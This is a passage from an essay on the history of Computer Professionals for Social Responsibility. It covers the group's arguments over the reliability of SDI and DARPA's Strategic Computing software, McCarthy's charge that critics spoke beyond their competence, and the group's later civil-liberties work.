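The office based its judgment largely on how software had become reliable in the past. People had come to trust large systems through years of use, and no earlier project was an adequate model for this one. The closest was Safeguard, an American missile defence whose developers had tested it by firing one or two missiles at a time towards a test version in the Pacific. Safeguard was designed to stop missiles in the final stage of their flight, and the United States had experience of writing software only for that kind of defence. Attacking missiles during launch and in space would add tasks that nobody had tried in battle.

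SDIO officials replied that the problems were manageable and that they could test the system adequately. They noted that the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ships had entered service without complete tests. Minuteman is a good precedent for the Eastport design, in which the parts work separately, but a poor one for a system whose parts must cooperate. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a reply from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejected the office's claims about the software and the danger of Soviet jamming.

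The office neither showed nor claimed that the software was impossible to write. Brooks might have been right that a good team could build it, but the team, the president and the public would have had no reliable way to find out before a war whether the team had succeeded. This is a good reason not to stake a country's survival on the shield, but a much weaker objection to research or to a limited defence that adds to an existing deterrent.

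### What became of the shield

Ornstein recalled that arguments over SDI divided colleagues, and that public debates, many of which CPSR arranged, made it a national issue. CPSR also toured the country with a slide show about the risks of computers in war, and several members wrote a book, *Computers in Battle – Will They Work?* Ornstein liked to think the group had helped limit the project, but he thought its cost and the repeated failures of experiments had probably done far more. Nothing in the record contradicts him. Cost estimates in the 1980s ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion, and by the end of the decade the Cold War was fading.

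The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan announced, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. Rosenberg wrote in 2007 that Parnas's twenty-year forecast had held. One of Rosenberg's readers objected that such forecasts are self-fulfilling because they discourage people from looking for better methods. Another thought that even an untested shield was better than none, since the Soviets could not have proved that it didn't work.

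The argument now applies to Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. That May he put its cost at about $175 billion, promised to have it working before his term ended in January 2029, and said that its success rate would be very close to 100 per cent. The programme was still in development in 2026. The plan again includes interceptors in orbit that would strike missiles soon after launch, so its software raises the same questions as in 1985 about coordination, testing and unfamiliar decoys. Stopping a few missiles from North Korea would be far easier than stopping a massive Russian attack, and engineers could rehearse much more of that defence. But Trump has promised near-perfection, a standard that the SDIO had disowned, and no rehearsal could show that the shield would meet it against Russia.

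## What computing professionals may claim in politics

Smith circulated CPSR's General Statement in 1982, and the group kept printing it in its annual reports until the mid-1980s. In the final version, which Finn and DuPont quote, the members said they were particularly alarmed that computers were increasingly adding to the danger of nuclear war. They also deplored how much of their knowledge and skill went into weapons that contribute "less to our security than to our common peril".

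Whether a weapon makes a country more secure depends on the other side's intentions, the balance of forces and much else that programmers do not study. In its newspaper advertisement of the same year, the group claimed only that faulty computers or human mistakes could start a war by accident. A supporter of Reagan's arms policy could have agreed with this claim and still rejected the General Statement.

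Smith thought that computer scientists had a duty to tell the public what their systems could not do. This is why the word "correctness" bothered him. An outsider who hears that a program is correct will take this as a promise that it will do what people want, and only the people who proved it correct know that they made no such promise.

### Unworkable or wrong

In July 1982 Suchman asked whether CPSR should oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computers. The group decided that at local meetings members could discuss the morality of weapons "designed for global warfare", as Suchman and Larson put it in the first newsletter, but that in public they would discuss only the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

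There were good reasons for this rule. Few of the people who could say that nuclear war was wrong could also explain why a warning system might fail. A technical argument could also persuade people who did not share the members' politics, and CPSR never required its members to agree on politics themselves. Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft, would hardly have publicly supported a campaign against military work in general.

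The drawback is that objecting to weapons as unreliable gives no reason to oppose reliable ones. An earlier group, Computer People for Peace, had been willing to say more. It began in New York in the late 1960s as Computer Professionals for Peace. According to the web page *Computer People for Peace*, members dropped "Professionals" in 1970 partly because it "smacked of elitism". They campaigned against racism in business and the use of computers for social control, and they raised bail money for a member of the Black Panthers. They also used technical arguments. In 1972 they told Congress that they could not design data banks with the protections the public needed, according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*.

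That group had about 200 members and had disbanded by 1974, whereas CPSR grew to 3,100 members. This comparison lends some support to Smith's approach, though CPSR also had a larger industry to recruit from and was active when the public feared nuclear war.

### The dispute over strategic computing

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman followed their 1984 article on the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) with an assessment in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society, which the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted. They wrote that they had no quarrel with "military projects as such" and did not question the power of AI. They objected to DARPA's hope that machines could make reliable decisions in critical military situations, where perhaps neither machines nor people could do so.

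They summarised DARPA's reasoning as follows. Battles were getting faster, so commanders relied more on computers. Existing computers were too inflexible to deal with surprises, so commanders had to fall back on people, who could not keep up either. The country therefore needed better computers. DARPA expected that a defence against nuclear missiles would require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, and it admitted that such a defence would face a very unpredictable situation.

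The authors replied that computers were worst at dealing with surprises. Someone giving a friend directions to their house does not mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do. Common sense was very hard to program because nobody can list in advance everything the friend might need to know. In the false alerts of earlier years, people with common sense had always had time to step in. The authors therefore wanted to keep AI out of decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

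They also held their own profession partly responsible for the government's confidence. AI researchers who wanted grants had made promises they could not keep, such as fully automatic translation, which many people in the 1950s had expected soon. When a program failed to "understand" something, researchers tended to change what they meant by the word. Politicians then took the claims literally. In April 1984 Senator Joseph Biden pressed a panel of officials on whether an error might provoke the Soviet Union into a real attack, and asked them to suppose the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden told Cooper he did not want him running the programme.

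This gives computer scientists a better reason to speak up than expertise alone. If their profession has given the public a false idea of what computers can do, they have a particular duty to correct it, whatever they think of the arms race. But at the end the authors also claimed that the pursuit of military superiority through technology had made the country less safe, and that the danger was "a profoundly human political problem". They may have been right, but these claims do not follow from the weakness of computers at common sense.

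Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at PARC, defended the programme in the same journal in July 1985. In *Strategic computing at DARPA* he called it ambitious, perhaps overscheduled and in places badly defined, "but basically sound". DARPA had spent only about 10 per cent of its budget on computer science, but Stefik explained that this made it the field's largest single source of money in the United States. It had paid for many of the most influential projects in computer science. A computer scientist who refused DARPA's money on principle would have had to stay out of work like the ARPANET, on which Ornstein had built his reputation.

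Stefik disagreed with his three colleagues less than it might seem. They had said the underlying research did not worry them, and a person could support all of it while refusing to let the resulting machines make decisions about nuclear war. They disagreed more sharply over who would direct the research, which DARPA planned to tie to military needs and strict timetables. Supporters hoped the programme would change computer science for generations, and Finn and DuPont observe that CPSR feared this. They add that DARPA's managers included the military applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. This supports Stefik's case, because scientists might have been able to use the money for general research, but it also supports the complaint about inflated promises.

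DARPA did not keep to its plan for long. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, reports that managers tried at least eight times to reorganise it. After about 1990 the government merged the programme into a larger effort on supercomputers and networks. The reviewer still thought it misleading to call the programme a failure.

### Speaking beyond one's competence

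In his letter of July 1985, McCarthy accused the scientists who opposed SDI of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against it. This was unfair to Parnas on the question of whether anybody could write reliable software for the shield, since he had spent two decades on software engineering. McCarthy also relied on his own authority, presenting his conclusion as the result of thirty years' research in computing and AI.

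The accusation is fairer when critics reject the whole programme because its software would be unreliable. A shield that might fail could still make Soviet planners hesitate, so opponents also needed an argument against a limited shield, and some gave one. In 1985 science and engineering professors signed a pledge, reprinted in *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), to take no part in SDI. They stated that a shield reliable enough to protect the population was not technically feasible, and that a more limited one would escalate the arms race and endanger arms control. A software engineer could vouch for part of the claim about feasibility, but judging the claim about the arms race required knowing how the Soviet Union was likely to respond. The *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, a petition among Berkeley computer scientists, called the programme "technically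 dubious and politically unwise", which at least separated the two judgments.

The same gap appears in the argument about launch on warning. Suppose such a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war by mistake, and the policy reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate Soviet attack from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 2 in 1,000 with the policy and 3 in 1,000 without it, so the policy makes the country safer. Now suppose the chance of an attack was only 1.5 in 1,000 to begin with, and the policy again reduces it to 1 in 1,000. The total risk with the policy is still about 2 in 1,000, but the country would be safer without it. The computers are equally unreliable in both cases. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the Soviet leadership, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of that.

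CPSR could reply that nobody knew the chance of a mistake either. If Smith was right that every model leaves something out, no proof or simulation could establish that chance. A president whose advisers called the risk negligible needed to hear this, and CPSR was well qualified to say it. But a programmer's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's on how cautious to be when nobody knows the risk, because that is a moral and political question.

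Parnas claimed less than CPSR and so had less to defend. Finn and DuPont quote his letter of resignation, in which he described money "dazzling everyone" on the advisory panel and speakers who could hardly hide their delight at the endless technical challenges of an unattainable goal. In 1986 CPSR's newsletter published his explanation, "Why I won't work on SDI: One view of professional responsibility". Beyond his technical judgment, his refusal required only the ordinary rule that an engineer should not take money for a job he believes nobody can do. Most defenders of SDI would have accepted that rule and disputed the judgment. But the rule would also let an engineer who thought the shield feasible work on it with a clear conscience, and many CPSR members would not have been satisfied with that. CPSR nevertheless gave Parnas its first award for social responsibility in 1987.

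McCarthy's remark about helping a cause concerns motive, and a political motive does not make an argument about software wrong. Still, most voters could not check the argument and had to decide whom to trust, so they could reasonably ask what the experts wanted. CPSR had been open about its motives, announcing its alarm about nuclear weapons in the General Statement. Defenders of military computing also had interests, since many of their laboratories depended on the Pentagon. Finn and DuPont think CPSR gained credibility because its members risked jobs and research contracts by criticising their own field.

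In a short note, *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), McCarthy proposed a different kind of group, one that would look for ways to improve society with computers. He suggested the name that CPSR had already been using for two years. One of his examples was a database that would stop people from practising medicine or law with forged degrees. He thought that public bodies and universities were especially slow to see such opportunities because they faced no competition and could not go bankrupt. This is an opinion about economics, and by the standard he applied to SDI's critics a year later, a computer scientist should have kept it to himself. But it was worth voicing, and professionals can reasonably offer political opinions as long as they do not present them as findings of their science.

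### If the machines became reliable

The 1984 paper's argument against SCI becomes weaker as AI gets better at handling surprises. According to the paper, the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child. Today's language models can give sensible advice about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. If a machine made fewer mistakes than an officer with the same few seconds to decide, an argument based only on reliability would favour the machine. The paper's better argument was that neither a person nor a machine should have to make such a decision so quickly.

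Other objections from the same circle did not depend on reliability. Winograd thought that expert systems could isolate experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* quotes him as calling this "perhaps the most subtle and dangerous consequence" of such systems. A more dependable system could make this isolation worse, because its users would have less reason to think about what it was doing. In March 1984, Ron Newman posted a message at PARC, *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*, about an article by Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT. Newman (1984) reported that she saw SCI as an example of misdirected economic and budgetary policy.

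Suchman later made the moral argument openly. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied more than 7,000 documents in which the Pentagon invited research proposals between 2007 and 2023. They argue that the label "basic research" lets academics avoid moral questions about the military uses of their work. In one call for research on laser sensing, for example, the Army mentioned that the technology could help aim artillery. They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise the progress of a military technology, admit that a difficulty remains and use it to justify more funding.

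DARPA's 1983 plan fits this pattern, since DARPA gave the inflexibility of existing computers as its reason for funding new ones. The plan also suggests a risk in Smith's approach that Suchman's question had hinted at. A critic who objects only that a weapon is unreliable gives its sponsors a reason to spend more on making it reliable. Smith could answer that some limits are permanent and that the public needs to hear about them. But he would also have had to persuade officials that those limits were permanent, and officials had every incentive to treat each one as a problem for further research.

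### The turn to civil liberties

CPSR's work on civil liberties began almost by accident in the mid-1980s, when Ornstein and Gary Chapman, the executive director, wanted more variety in the newsletter and received good articles on the subject. At first the work suited the group's expertise. The FBI planned to upgrade its national crime database, and CPSR argued that the system was unreliable and might flag the wrong people, and that it would invade privacy. The FBI dropped a proposal to track people who had not been charged with any crime, and CPSR's 1988 report received public credit for the decision.

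By 1990 the Cold War was ending and foundations were giving less money. That year the newly founded Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties, the largest donation in CPSR's history. CPSR's Washington office was soon lobbying officials, although the organization's early guidelines had described its work as mainly educational and ruled out lobbying for particular laws.

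Some of the founding members objected before a leadership retreat in 1991. Winograd wrote that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones", and that his own professional knowledge had little to do with it. Ornstein could not see how to argue that CPSR's expertise qualified it to comment on most of the problems. They were holding CPSR to much the same standard that McCarthy had applied to the critics of SDI. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR into a civil liberties group and a "left-wing computer-professional community". His wording suggests that he wanted the computer professionals to keep their politics, though he also asked them to stay close to what they knew.

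The FBI case shows that Winograd and Ornstein were right about much of the new work but not about the whole subject. A computer scientist can estimate how often a database will confuse two people with similar names. But neither computer scientists nor lawyers have final authority on the different question of how many such mistakes a free society should accept in order to catch a criminal.

After its peak in 1988–89, CPSR's membership fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995. The decline began before the Electronic Frontier Foundation's gift, as the fear of nuclear war was fading. This suggests that CPSR did not lose its members by abandoning its expertise. By 1993 it was urging the Clinton administration to build a national computer network that would serve communities as well as business, and it had become rather like the organisation McCarthy had proposed in 1984.

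### Who else should have had a say

Finn and DuPont admire the early CPSR and offer it as a model for computer professionals today. They call its technical arguments "diligent, consistent, and conservative", and morally courageous because they were professionally risky. But they also think the group saw the world from the position of an elite. A few miles from PARC, many of the workers who made silicon chips were immigrant women exposed to toxic chemicals, and companies fired people who tried to organise unions. For these workers, responsible computing would have included safe factories and clean water. Finn and DuPont add that the founders, by presenting themselves as the professionals who knew best, prepared the way for the later CPSR, which worked more like a body of technical experts advising the government.

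CPSR's members could have known about the factories. In 1985 the radical magazine Science for the People printed an article on health hazards in the chip industry in the same issue, *Computing the Future*, as one on SCI. In CPSR's defence, a small group of volunteers who feared nuclear war had reason to concentrate on preventing it, and the lack of chip workers among its writers did not make what the group said about software any less true. But the members could not tell from their expertise which of computing's harms mattered most, and chip workers knew things relevant to that question that researchers at PARC did not. CPSR took up the issue around 1990, when it led a successful campaign to make SEMATECH, a chip-making consortium partly funded by the Pentagon, consult environmental groups and labour unions.
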